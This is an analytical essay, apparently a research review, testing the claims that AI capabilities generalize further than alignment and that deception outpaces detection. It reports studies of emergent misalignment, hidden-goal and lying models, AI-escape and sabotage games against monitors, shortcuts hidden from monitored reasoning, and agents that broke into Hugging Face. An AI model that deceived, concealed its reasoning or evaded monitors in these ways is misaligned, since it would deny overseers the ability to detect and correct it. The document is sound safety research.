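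One objection is that developers also train models on human preferences, so bad conduct gets corrected too. The usual reply is that this correction comes from people, or from graders that people built, and a capable model can fool both. Developers can improve a faulty grader, but only after they notice the fault. Optimists answer that the grader doesn't have to be perfect, because rewards can shape a model's habits without making it want the reward, just as people learn from pleasure all their lives and still care about other things. The two sides disagree about how much a grader's errors shape the model's motives, which experiments could measure.

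Researchers could also test the point about self-repair by planting two flaws in a small model, so that it applies the false logarithm rule in 30% of relevant problems and encourages dependence in 30% of relevant conversations. They would then let it work for several weeks on projects in which mistakes have consequences, allowing it to revise its own notes but never grading its conduct. Bushnaq's argument implies that the first flaw would shrink more than the second, for example to 5% and 28%. If the second shrank as much as the first, that would count against the argument. Because both flaws start at the same rate, the same flaw would show the larger reduction whether the change is measured in percentage points, ratios or log-odds.

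### Why alignment might reach further

Millidge's argument, as Byrnes summarizes it, starts from the claim that people usually find it much easier to say what they want to happen than to make it happen. Somebody who has no idea how to create a super-plague can still firmly oppose creating one. So if a model can learn preferences from people at all, it can learn preferences about things that nobody can do yet. When the model is unsure, it can ask or act cautiously.

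A related argument is that alignment needs much less training than capability, because a model that predicts human writing has to learn a good deal about what people value. Developers then only have to connect its behaviour to what it already knows. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarize text cost thousands. Pessimists reply that knowing what people value is different from caring about it, since a con artist often knows exactly what the victim wants.

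Millidge's argument also depends on how good people's preferences are. Byrnes points out that governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though, in Byrnes's view, the risk of a leak far outweighs the benefits. An AI that faithfully learned what governments want would help with that research. If we want an AI that questions such preferences, we can't also rely on them to guide it. Alignment could therefore generalize perfectly and still not be enough, though this example doesn't show that alignment fails to generalize.

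Most of the historical evidence for the pessimists comes from human evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this evidence is irrelevant. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the moment when an AI starts to work very well far outside its training. Humans went through something similar, but Pope attributes it to a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but culture allowed humans to pass some of their learning on.

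Pope's estimate of the effect assumes that a brain updates twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, that makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers have no similar speedup available, because they already put most of their computing into training one large model instead of millions of short-lived ones.

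Pope doesn't rule out fast progress. AI systems could speed up AI research or collect their own training data, and Pope considers the second riskier for alignment. But researchers can study both in existing systems. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that no advance would catastrophically interfere with any technique. Pope suggests picking a pair at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. A single catastrophic failure among the 88 pairs would refute the prediction, but Pope didn't say how large a loss of effectiveness counts as catastrophic.

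Even 88 successes would be weak evidence against Soares. The eleven advances are engineering improvements, such as better-tuned training and more efficient use of memory, whereas Soares is worried about a leap. Pope also made an exception for techniques that rely on the details of a model's internal structure, and a new design could make those techniques useless.

### Two questions under one slogan

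In an online discussion of the slogan, one reader asked what "further" meant. It sounded as if skills would work in a wider range of environments than honesty or niceness, but the arguments hadn't established that. They instead supported the claim that if developers train an AI on varied tasks with human feedback, hoping for both general skill and robust alignment, they will by default get only the skill. The slogan's defender agreed that this was what it meant.

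One of the two claims can be true while the other is false. Suppose developers train 100 models, all of which behave well in training. Ninety develop general skill, but only 30 acquire the intended motive, while the other 70 behave well for some other reason. The developers then give all the models unfamiliar tasks.

| | Capability | Alignment | What is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired in training | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | Capability |
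| Kept on unfamiliar tasks, once acquired | 54 of 90 (60%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | Alignment |
| Present on unfamiliar tasks | 54 of 100 | 27 of 100 | Capability |

Yudkowsky's slogan is true of the first row and Millidge's of the second. Most of the models that misbehaved had never been aligned. An experimenter who assumed that every model that behaved well in training was aligned would miss the distinction between the rows. They would think that alignment had dropped from 100 models to 27 and capability only from 90 to 54, and so that alignment generalized less far.

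Byrnes reconciles the two camps in a similar way. The optimists argue that an AI with a robust motive to be helpful can apply it in many different situations. The pessimists doubt that the motive is robust, particularly in a system that keeps changing its own ideas and options.

Byrnes illustrates such a system with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has taught them anything, because they generate ideas, keep those that make sense, and build on them. An AI that did this unaided would create its own distribution shift, because it would keep arriving at concepts and plans that did not exist when people trained it. Its skill should survive that shift, since checking ideas against evidence works in any orderly universe, but nothing comparable would check its motives.

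How much this matters depends on supervision. Millidge's argument applies if people take part in every round, because they can then say what they think of each new option as it appears, which they can't do if the system runs alone. Byrnes thinks many optimists imagine people taking part because that is how language models are used today. He is mostly pessimistic because he expects developers to build systems that run alone.

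That also limits what today's evidence can show. When a reader argued that gradual progress would give plenty of warning, Byrnes replied that the transition had not started, so current models couldn't settle the dispute. Byrnes thought language models had improved because people gave them more data and better training, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains.

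AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, where software can check a proof. Byrnes's standard is stricter because it also covers fields such as law and military strategy, which have no such checker.

### Human evolution as a test without a scale

Both sides of the dispute over evolution mostly agree about the facts. People use contraception, and in most countries women have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each that would keep the population stable. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as failed alignment, because natural selection rewarded only reproduction and produced a species that can fly to the moon but uses contraception. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace consider humans an alignment success. In Byrnes's summary, they reply that humans haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets.

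| Measure of alignment with reproduction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People pursue reproduction as an explicit goal | Hardly anyone does | Failure |
| Births per woman, compared with replacement | Below it in most countries | Failure |
| Number of people alive | More than 8 billion, up from a few million at most | Success |
| People still have the drives that led to reproduction | They do | Success |

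The result depends on the baseline as well as the measure. Nobody pursued reproduction as an explicit goal 100,000 years ago either, since nobody knew about genes. The first row therefore shows that humans never had this alignment, not that they lost it when they became more capable.

The date matters too. If women had 1.4 children each, every generation would be about two thirds the size of the last. After ten generations, the population would be about 1.7% of its original size, and the third row would look like a failure.

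Soares has good units for the capabilities half of the comparison. Humans with machines outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. But there is no common scale for comparing these gains with a fall in the number of children per woman.

Byrnes explains the missing scale with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans to reproduce successfully, leaves them alone for 100,000 years and then returns. If people had replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might see that as an improvement or a catastrophe, depending on what she wanted. She could have designed the same ancient humans with either attitude, so studying humans can't tell us which is right. The question is even harder to answer for evolution, which had no intentions. AI developers are in a better position because they can write down what they want before training starts.

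Pope's more basic objection is that comparing modern people with their ancestors reveals little about how far a motive generalizes once someone has it. When an AI fails to generalize, the same trained system behaves differently in a new environment. Modern people learn from birth in the modern world, so they are a new training run, not ancient humans moved into a new environment.

Even if that is right, we can still learn something from the comparison about which motives a system acquires. The same innate rewards produce different desires in a world with ice cream and video games than in one without them. A developer who reuses an old reward system with new training data could likewise get motives they didn't expect.

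### What the experiments measured

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) showed that agents can keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal after a single change to their environment. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents kept collecting ones they didn't need.

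The agents' goal of running to the right survived the shift very well, as did their capabilities. Nothing in training distinguished that goal from the intended one, so the agents probably never acquired the intended goal. The experiment therefore supports the claim about what training produces by default, rather than the claim that capability outlasts alignment. That default depends on how well the training data separate the intended goal from other goals, since the failure became less common when the coin was placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. These agents also knew nothing about people, whereas a language model probably has some idea of what someone who asks for a coin wants.

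Behavior that a language model learns in one narrow task can spread surprisingly far. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

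The result supports both sides. The good conduct OpenAI had trained into the model was fragile, since a small amount of extra training broke it. But the model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant it was, as well as a bad habit about code, and this affected its answers on other subjects. If bad character can spread from one domain to others, good character may too.

Owain Evans, who worked on that study, discussed this possibility in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He also described a model trained on innocuous personal preferences of Hitler's, such as his favourite soup and composer. After training, the model began to identify as Hitler. The training data would have passed even a thorough safety audit. Conduct can therefore generalize a long way in a direction that developers didn't intend and couldn't easily have foreseen.

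The evidence on whether good conduct generalizes is mixed. OpenAI found that beneficial behaviour spread from one domain to unrelated ones, but its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result. During midtraining, a stage between a model's general training on text and its training as an assistant, OpenAI trained one version of a model on documents that encouraged alignment and another on documents that encouraged misalignment. The two versions differed on tests that resembled the documents, but the gap closed as the tests became less similar. Their alignment scores were not substantially different on realistic chat and agent tests.

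This is close to the design needed to test a claim about how far something generalizes, because the tests can be ordered by their distance from training. OpenAI described the results as early and limited its claims to the model it tested. The results also cover only alignment. To compare alignment with capabilities, researchers could use the same documents to teach a skill, such as an invented programming language, and find out how far from training the model can still use it. If the skill weakened with distance as quickly as alignment did, the problem would lie in this way of teaching rather than in alignment.

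Alignment training generalized better in Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The best method against deception made models safer without reducing their capability. The models were still safer in Petri, a multi-turn conversation audit, and the method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

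Like OpenAI's finding about beneficial behaviour, this is better evidence of what a serious attempt can achieve than of what happens by default. It also doesn't show which property generalizes further, because both were still intact at the largest shift reported.

Anthropic reports "safety headroom closed", the share of the distance from the starting score to a perfect score that a method covers. An improvement from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the headroom, and so does one from 96% to 99%, because each removes three quarters of the failures. The measure is therefore based on counting failures, which also made alignment look worse than capability when good conduct fell from 98% to 94% and task success fell from 50% to 40%.

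Some failures are hard to classify as failures of capability or of alignment. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models often seem to barely try on tasks whose results are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. The post contrasts this with Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which suggest that the models are very well aligned. These are one user's impressions, with no count of how often the failures occur, and newer models have come out since.

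Suppose a model writes a poor essay on such a task. Its capability failed to generalize if it couldn't do better, but its alignment failed if it could have done better and didn't try, because capability is what a system can do when it is trying. Two evaluators could agree on the quality of every essay and still disagree about which generalized further. They could test this by training the model briefly on a few dozen excellent essays. If its essays on other topics then improved sharply, it probably had the ability all along.

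Tasks like these also expose a weak point in Yudkowsky's argument. Events quickly show that a bridge design is bad, but they may take decades to show that an economic strategy is bad, and they may never show that a philosophical argument is bad. If capabilities generalize because the world provides feedback, they should generalize less where feedback is slow or absent. METR's finding that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments fits this. In such fields, capabilities might not generalize any further than alignment.

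### Three versions that could fail

The slogan can be turned into at least three claims that evidence could refute. The numbers below are examples, and readers can substitute their own before the test begins.

| | Acquired by default | Lasts under larger shifts | Survives learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ordinary training produces general skill more often than the intended goal | Once both are present, skill holds up under larger shifts than good conduct does | As a system learns without people, its skill grows and its conduct gets worse |
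| Scale | Share of 100 separately trained models that pass each test | Number of times that task length can double before each rate falls below 80% | Direction of change on each test, and percentage points for conduct |
| Baseline | The models before training, which pass neither test | The same model on tasks as long as those in training, with 95% on both tests | The same system before it starts to learn alone |
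| Margin | 20 percentage points | One doubling | A fall in good conduct of 5 points |
| Condition | Developers made no special effort to separate the intended goal from its rivals | No further training between tests | Skill rises for three months without new data or design changes from people |
| Refuted if | The 95% interval for skill's lead is entirely below 20 points | In most of the models tested, conduct lasts through as many doublings as skill, or more | Skill rises, and the 95% interval for the fall in conduct is entirely below 5 points |

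In the first version, a model passes the alignment test if it pursues the intended goal in at least nine out of ten trials that distinguish this goal from its rivals, as moving the coin did. A hundred models are enough for a useful answer. If about half passed each test, the standard error of the difference in pass rates would be around 7 percentage points, so a tie would be 2.8 standard errors below the margin.

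This version has the most support. The coin experiment shows that training can produce skill without the intended goal, and Bushnaq gives a plausible reason to expect the same of larger systems. But the experiment used small agents and training that didn't distinguish the intended goal from the one they learned. Language models start with much more information about what people want, so we can't assume that skill would still lead by 20 points. OpenAI's success with beneficial training doesn't refute this version, because that success took special effort.

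The second version compares skill and conduct on the same tasks, with tests matched so that both start at 95%. Even if nothing about a model changed, both rates would fall as tasks became longer, because there is more time for something to go wrong. If the risk per hour stayed constant, a 95% rate would drop to 90%, 81% and 66% after one, two and three doublings in length. Skill and conduct would then both last through two doublings, and the claim would fail. The claim therefore requires more than long tasks offering more opportunities for misconduct.

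The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Alignment weakened with distance from training in OpenAI's midtraining experiment but held in Anthropic's experiment. Neither experiment tracked both capability and alignment through the same series of shifts until one of them failed. Researchers could run that test on existing models, because it needs only longer tasks and some temptation to misbehave.

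The third version is Byrnes's concern in testable form. It assumes very little about the scales, since it is mainly the claim that one quantity rises while the other falls. Evaluators can check whether its condition holds without looking at conduct, but the claim still needs a deadline.

There is almost no evidence yet for or against this version. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved badly while working without close supervision, but the incident provides no measurements from before and after three months of learning, so it can't show whether their conduct had become worse or had been poor from the start. The experiment with two planted flaws could test part of the mechanism sooner, because it only requires a model that revises its own notes for a few weeks.

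## Testing "deception becomes easier than detection"

People can correct an AI system that behaves badly only if they notice. In a 2022 online discussion of why capabilities might generalize further than alignment, one participant doubted that people would always notice. The participant argued that helping people avoid being fooled could serve as the main safeguard only if it were easier than fooling them in almost every case. Otherwise, a system trying to mislead people would target the cases in which they are fallible. Based on real contests between deceivers and those who try to expose them, the participant expected plenty of cases in which the exposing side has no winning strategy. Someone replied that people's judgments are unreliable mainly in borderline cases, and that methods such as debate between AI systems exist to help people understand what matters in the other cases.

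The guiding hypothesis of *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) is that "deception scales more quickly than detection". This compares how quickly two skills grow, whereas the 2022 claim concerns the hardest cases. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies on nine subjects and 10% on a tenth. It catches 86.5% on average, but a deceiver who knows the weak subject and can stick to it gets away with nine lies in ten. A high average is therefore weak evidence against the 2022 claim. The weak subject is also little evidence for the *WOLF* hypothesis, because it doesn't show how quickly either skill is growing.

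### Level, trend and what the detector reads

Here, deception is ahead of detection at a given time if most lies succeed, and the trend favours deception if a larger share of lies succeeds as models improve.

The answer may also depend on what information the detector uses. Some detectors use only a model's messages to others, some also use the reasoning that many models write before answering, and others use the activity inside the network.

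### Two ratings for each model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran the clearest test on a single scale. They had up to 14 language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer played by the other. Each model played both sides and received two Elo ratings, one as deceiver and one as detector. They plotted both ratings against general ability, measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The slope of each line shows how many points of skill accompany one point of general ability. We can compare the slopes because both ratings come from the same games and so share a unit.

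In Mafia, one secret killer faced five villagers. For these models and rules, deception and detection ratings both rose roughly in line with general ability, but detection rose more steeply.

In Debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge that couldn't see the source material picked a winner. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues expected this of the debaters, because a more capable model also argues better for the true answer. The result may therefore not carry over to a model that talks to a user alone, with no equally capable opponent to argue against it. They used only 20 questions from each of four collections. Two of the other collections gave similar results, and on the fourth neither skill changed much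 with capability.

In a third game, one model role-played an AI trying to escape from a company while another model, the monitor, tried to contain it. The escaping side's rating stayed mostly constant, while the monitor's rose. In a code-auditing game, deceivers' ratings started lower than detectors' but rose faster, because more capable models produced working sabotage more often, not because they hid it better.

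These results count against the hypothesis as a general law, since deception improved less than detection in three of the four games. The hypothesis could still hold in particular kinds of work.

### Why the rules set the level

Whether the deceiver or the detector has the higher rating depends on the rules of the game. Giving the killer in Mafia an accomplice, for example, would raise the killers' share of wins without making any model a better liar. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend that designers choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the deceiver.

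The slopes don't depend on the rules in such an obvious way, but they aren't enough to predict what will happen with later models, because that also depends on who does the detecting. Suppose that at a general ability of 1100, deceivers are rated 1000 and detectors 900, and that each further 100 points of general ability adds 50 points to a model's rating as a deceiver and 80 to its rating as a detector. The table gives the detector's chance of winning.

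| Deceiver's general ability | Detector equally able | Detector stays at 1100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 36% | 36% |
| 1300 | 44% | 24% |
| 1500 | 53% | 15% |

The slopes are the same in both columns, but detection overtakes deception in the left-hand column and falls sharply in the right-hand one. The right-hand column applies if the detectors are people without AI assistance, or an old model that developers trust and don't replace. If developers replace the model but always keep it 200 points less able than the deceiver, its chance of detecting the deception rises instead, from 24% against a deceiver at 1300 to 31% against one at 1500.

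Engels and colleagues also studied bridging such a gap in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly more capable one, which then checks the next, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so three checks that each work 80% of the time give only a 51% chance of overall success. They estimated that, with a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Detection can therefore gain more from ability than deception does, as it did in Mafia, and still usually fail against a much more capable deceiver.

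Extending the lines to the models of late 2026 is risky. The 14 models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, and the experiments took place between February and April 2025. Engels and colleagues assume that a skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game, where models stopped improving after finding the perfect strategy. If detection levels off before deception does, deception will then improve faster, even though detection had the steeper slope in 2025. The models also lied because their instructions told them to, so the deception ratings don't measure how well a model would pursue a deception of its own.

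### Three skills in one formula

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) reduced Mafia to a single exchange between three players. The game starts with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The survivors talk for two rounds and then vote. The detective accuses the mafioso, the mafioso usually accuses the detective, and the remaining villager must decide whom to believe.

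If *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning, the proposed formula is

log-odds of *p* = *v*(*m* − *d*).

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If *m* equals *d*, or if *v* is zero, the villager's vote is a coin toss. Costa and Vicente derived the formula from these two conditions and the assumption that only the difference between *m* and *d* matters.

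They tested ten models in 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations. Thirty numbers, three per model, summarize all the results. To check the formula, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the rest. The average squared error was 77% smaller than if they had always predicted a 50% chance. The largest errors came where the formula gave the mafioso a high chance of winning, so it is less reliable in the cases where deception works best.

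Suppose that *m* is 1.5, *d* is 2.5 and *v* is 1.2. The log-odds are 1.2 × (1.5 − 2.5) = −1.2, and the mafioso wins 23% of the time. Now double *m* and *d* and halve *v*. The log-odds are 0.6 × (3 − 5) = −1.2, exactly as before. The same holds for every combination of models, because

(*v*/2) × (2*m* − 2*d*) = *v*(*m* − *d*).

No number of games could show which set of values is right. In the first set, deception is a little higher than detection (1.5 against 1.2), and in the second it is five times as high (3 against 0.6). If we halve *m* and *d* and double *v*, detection is higher (2.4 against 0.75). Whether a model deceives better than it detects therefore has no answer on this scale. We can compare deception with disclosure, because any permitted change multiplies both by the same factor. In all three sets *m* is below *d*, so we can say that this mafioso is less persuasive than this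 detective.

Gains in *m* and *v* are no easier to compare than levels, because doubling *m* doubles its gain and halving *v* halves its gain. But the formula still predicts who wins, which is often what people want to know. Suppose a new generation raises *m* to 2.0 and *v* to 1.8, and the old detective stays in place.

| Mafioso | Villager | Log-odds | Mafioso wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | −1.2 | 23% |
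| New | Old | −0.6 | 35% |
| Old | New | −1.8 | 14% |
| New | New | −0.9 | 29% |

Each upgrade by itself moves the log-odds by 0.6, so the two look equally large. Together they raise the mafioso's chance from 23% to 29%. Deception therefore became easier in this game, and this holds under any rescaling. But the conclusion depends on the detective. If the new generation also raised *d* from 2.5 to 3.0, the mafioso's chance would fall to 14%.

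"Detection" is also a loose name for *v*, because a villager with a high *v* more reliably follows the more persuasive speaker. That leads to the truth only if the detective is more persuasive than the mafioso. With *m* one point above *d*, raising *v* from 1 to 2 raises the mafioso's chance from 73% to 88%. The formula has no term for a villager's ability to see through skilled lies.

Mafiosos won 35.4% of the games overall, so the side trying to expose them won more often. But that side had a detective who knew the answer, and speaking order mattered too, since mafiosos who spoke last won 41.5% of the time. Detection also didn't depend simply on general ability. The lightweight Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with 85.7% correct votes, while Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly 50.6% of the time, about the same as a coin flip. Engels and colleagues' upward trend line for detectors in Mafia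 is therefore an average with large exceptions.

### Studies that measure one skill or hold ability fixed

Testing the hypothesis that Agarwal and colleagues started from would require models of different ability, but they didn't vary ability. They ran 100 games of Werewolf, a relative of Mafia, with two werewolves among eight players. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. This produces separate scores for lying and for spotting lies, which is an advantage over studies that record only who wins. The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers 10, so deceivers were ahead under those rules.

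The scores for individual statements are hard to trust. A statement counted as deceptive if its speaker labelled it that way, and ordinary villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, nearly the same share as the werewolves (76%). Observers agreed with the speakers' labels 52% of the time. Because speakers labelled about 69% of all statements deceptive, an observer who called everything deceptive would have agreed more often. The published figures also conflict. The summary refers to 7,320 statements and to werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns, but the detailed results cover 324 statements.

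In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew, with Llama 3.2 playing every role. They used another model to sort the deceptive statements by type. About 91% were equivocation (vague or noncommittal talk), and only 2% were outright falsehoods. The type of deception didn't predict who won, but adding impostors sharply reduced the crew's chances. Because the study used one model and didn't score detection separately, it can't show whether either skill is improving faster than the other. It does suggest that a detector of false statements could miss most deception.

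In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built detectors of that kind, called probes. A probe is a small program that learns to recognize something from a model's internal activity, in this case that the model is stating what it believes to be false. The researchers trained probes on up to 153,000 labelled transcripts, then tested them on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work. After each step, they had the agent deny doing anything the user hadn't asked for and used the probe to assess whether the denial was a lie.

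They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad step a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 50%. The best probe reached 98.7% on one set of tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger when the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1%. On one large model, a probe then flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor based on another strong model. Probes did much worse on the smallest model of each family than on the larger ones, and kept improving as the researchers added training data.

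Detection from internal activity mostly got easier as models grew, but the researchers didn't measure how well the same models deceive, so we can't compare the two trends. Rating deception and detection separately may not even make sense, because a probe relies on the deceiver's own representation of what is true. The deceiver's ability may therefore help the detector too.

| Study | Deception | Detection | Models of different ability |
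|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | How often speakers lied, and who won | Other players' judgments | No |
| Milkowski and Weninger | How impostors misled, and who won | Not scored separately | No |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Not measured | Probes and monitors | Yes |

Only Agarwal and colleagues scored both deception and detection, but they did so at a single level of ability. The earlier comparison of AI and human games of Mafia had a similar gap, because it varied the deceiver and kept the detector fixed.

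### Lies that leave no record

The organizers of a game know who the killer is, but outside games a lie that works looks like an honest answer, so the record contains only the lies that were caught. Suppose monitors catch 80 lies in one year and 80 in the next. The record would be the same whether the models told 100 lies each year or told 100 in the first year and 400 in the second, with the share caught falling from 80% to 20%.

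A fall in the number of caught lies is just as ambiguous, because models may have become more honest or better at lying. If a pessimist attributes a fall to better lying and a rise to more lying, no number of caught lies could count against the pessimist's view. The same is true of an optimist who attributes a fall to more honesty and a rise to better detection.

Using two detectors helps a little in estimating how many lies go undetected. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate how many fish a lake holds, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. If one detector catches 60 lies, a second catches 50, and 30 are caught by both, the first has caught 60% of the second's lies. If it also catches 60% of all lies, there were 100 in total, and both detectors missed 20. This assumes that the detectors fail independently. If there were another 100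 lies that neither detector could ever catch, these counts would not change, and the estimate would omit those lies.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen shortcuts becoming much rarer. Google could detect the increase only because it had some way to recognize shortcuts that the model didn't mention.

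In the 2022 discussion, one optimist proposed penalizing a model whenever people catch it lying, hoping it would learn to be honest but conceding that it might learn something else. Google's model instead learned to leave a shortcut out of its reasoning, which isn't necessarily an attempt to deceive anyone. The case supports a narrow version of the claim, that training against a detector makes that detector less useful. Developers can avoid this by not training against the detector, and Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

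### Planted lies

Researchers can avoid the missing-data problem by planting lies themselves. If they instruct 500 agents to hide a side task and a detector flags 400, they know it missed 100. Repeating the test with each generation of models would show whether the share it misses is rising.

It is hard to be sure that a model trained to lie is actually lying. A model trained to claim the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence without believing anything. A detector that finds no lie would then be right, but the researchers would record a failure. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

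They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals what they believe. One of them believes that its user is a woman, and it uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny knowing it, and then does so.

Three detectors that didn't read the reasoning did poorly on these models, with balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score about 0.50. The same detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that the researchers had asked for. A fourth detector, which read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on these models, but Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying, which favoured that detector.

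The same study tested the four detectors on requested lies from 31 models of very different sizes. All four did better on more capable models, so the trend for requested lies favoured detection. The models trained to lie were made from two models of the same size, so they can't show a trend.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. The AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last. These scores are much better than the earlier ones, which were close to guessing, although AUROC and balanced accuracy aren't on the same scale. The models hadn't changed, so the improvement came from better detectors. Anyone who predicts that detection will fall behind should therefore say whether they mean today's detectors or the best ones available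 at the time.

Researchers can't use planted lies to measure how often models lie when nobody has arranged it. Planted lies also can't include lies that no method can detect, because researchers have to verify what the model really believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this circular. Researchers may also not know how to plant the most worrying lies.

A model may also believe different things in different roles. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer paying business customers toward a fictional company and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the system prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally and also denied having the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in its free-tier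 role. If so, the probe was correct not to flag the denials, but an auditor who questioned the model only in that role would still have missed that it steers paying customers.

For these reasons, a detector's failure on planted lies is more informative than its success. Missing lies that people designed to be verifiable shows a clear weakness, but a detector that catches them all may still miss lies that arose in some other way.

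### Four versions that could fail

The slogan covers at least four claims that evidence could refute. The numbers, including the margins, are examples.

| Version | What would refute it | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ability: for every 100 points of general ability, models gain at least 10 rating points more as deceivers than as detectors | The 95% interval for the difference is entirely below 10 points | Mostly against, in games with models from early 2025 |
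| Fixed detector: a detector that never changes catches at least 10 percentage points fewer lies from models three generations newer | The 95% interval for the fall is entirely below 10 points | Mixed |
| Internal activity: with 1% false alarms, the best probe for each model catches at least 10 percentage points fewer lies in the most capable models than in the least capable | The 95% interval for the fall is entirely below 10 points | Against, for lies on request |
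| Weak spots: given three months and a fixed budget, a team can produce 200 verified lies of one kind, of which a named detector misses more than half | The team fails | In favour for some detectors of mid-2026 |

Whether deception becomes easier against a fixed detector depends on the task. In Mafia, deceivers' ratings rose with ability, so an unchanged detector would catch fewer of them. *Hoodwinked* gives similar evidence, since players banished the more advanced killers less often. But in Debate, deceivers' ratings stayed flat, so an unchanged judge would do about as well against more capable debaters. The fixed-detector version of the claim matters most for human reviewers, and the games among AI models didn't test them.

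The version of the claim about internal activity has the clearest evidence against it, but that evidence covers only lies that researchers asked models to tell. To test it on trained-in lies, researchers would have to plant the same hidden goal in small and large models and check equally carefully that each model believes it has the goal.

The version about weak spots is closest to the 2022 argument and has the best support. Cooney and colleagues produced a kind of lie that two earlier detectors could hardly distinguish from honesty. But within four months newer probes caught most of the same models, so the weak spot was specific to the earlier detectors. In the long run, the claim depends on whether deceivers find new weak spots faster than researchers fix them.

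No study described here let models and detectors adapt to each other. Cooney and colleagues call one part of such a test, training models directly against the detectors, an important next step. Researchers could then retrain the detector on the lies it missed, train the models against the new detector, and continue for ten rounds. After each retraining, they would record the share of lies the detector caught, using planted lies so that they could count the misses. If that share fell from 90% in the first round to 60% in the tenth, deception would be improving faster than detection. If it stayed near 90%, that would count against the claim, at least for the kinds of lies that people know how to plant.
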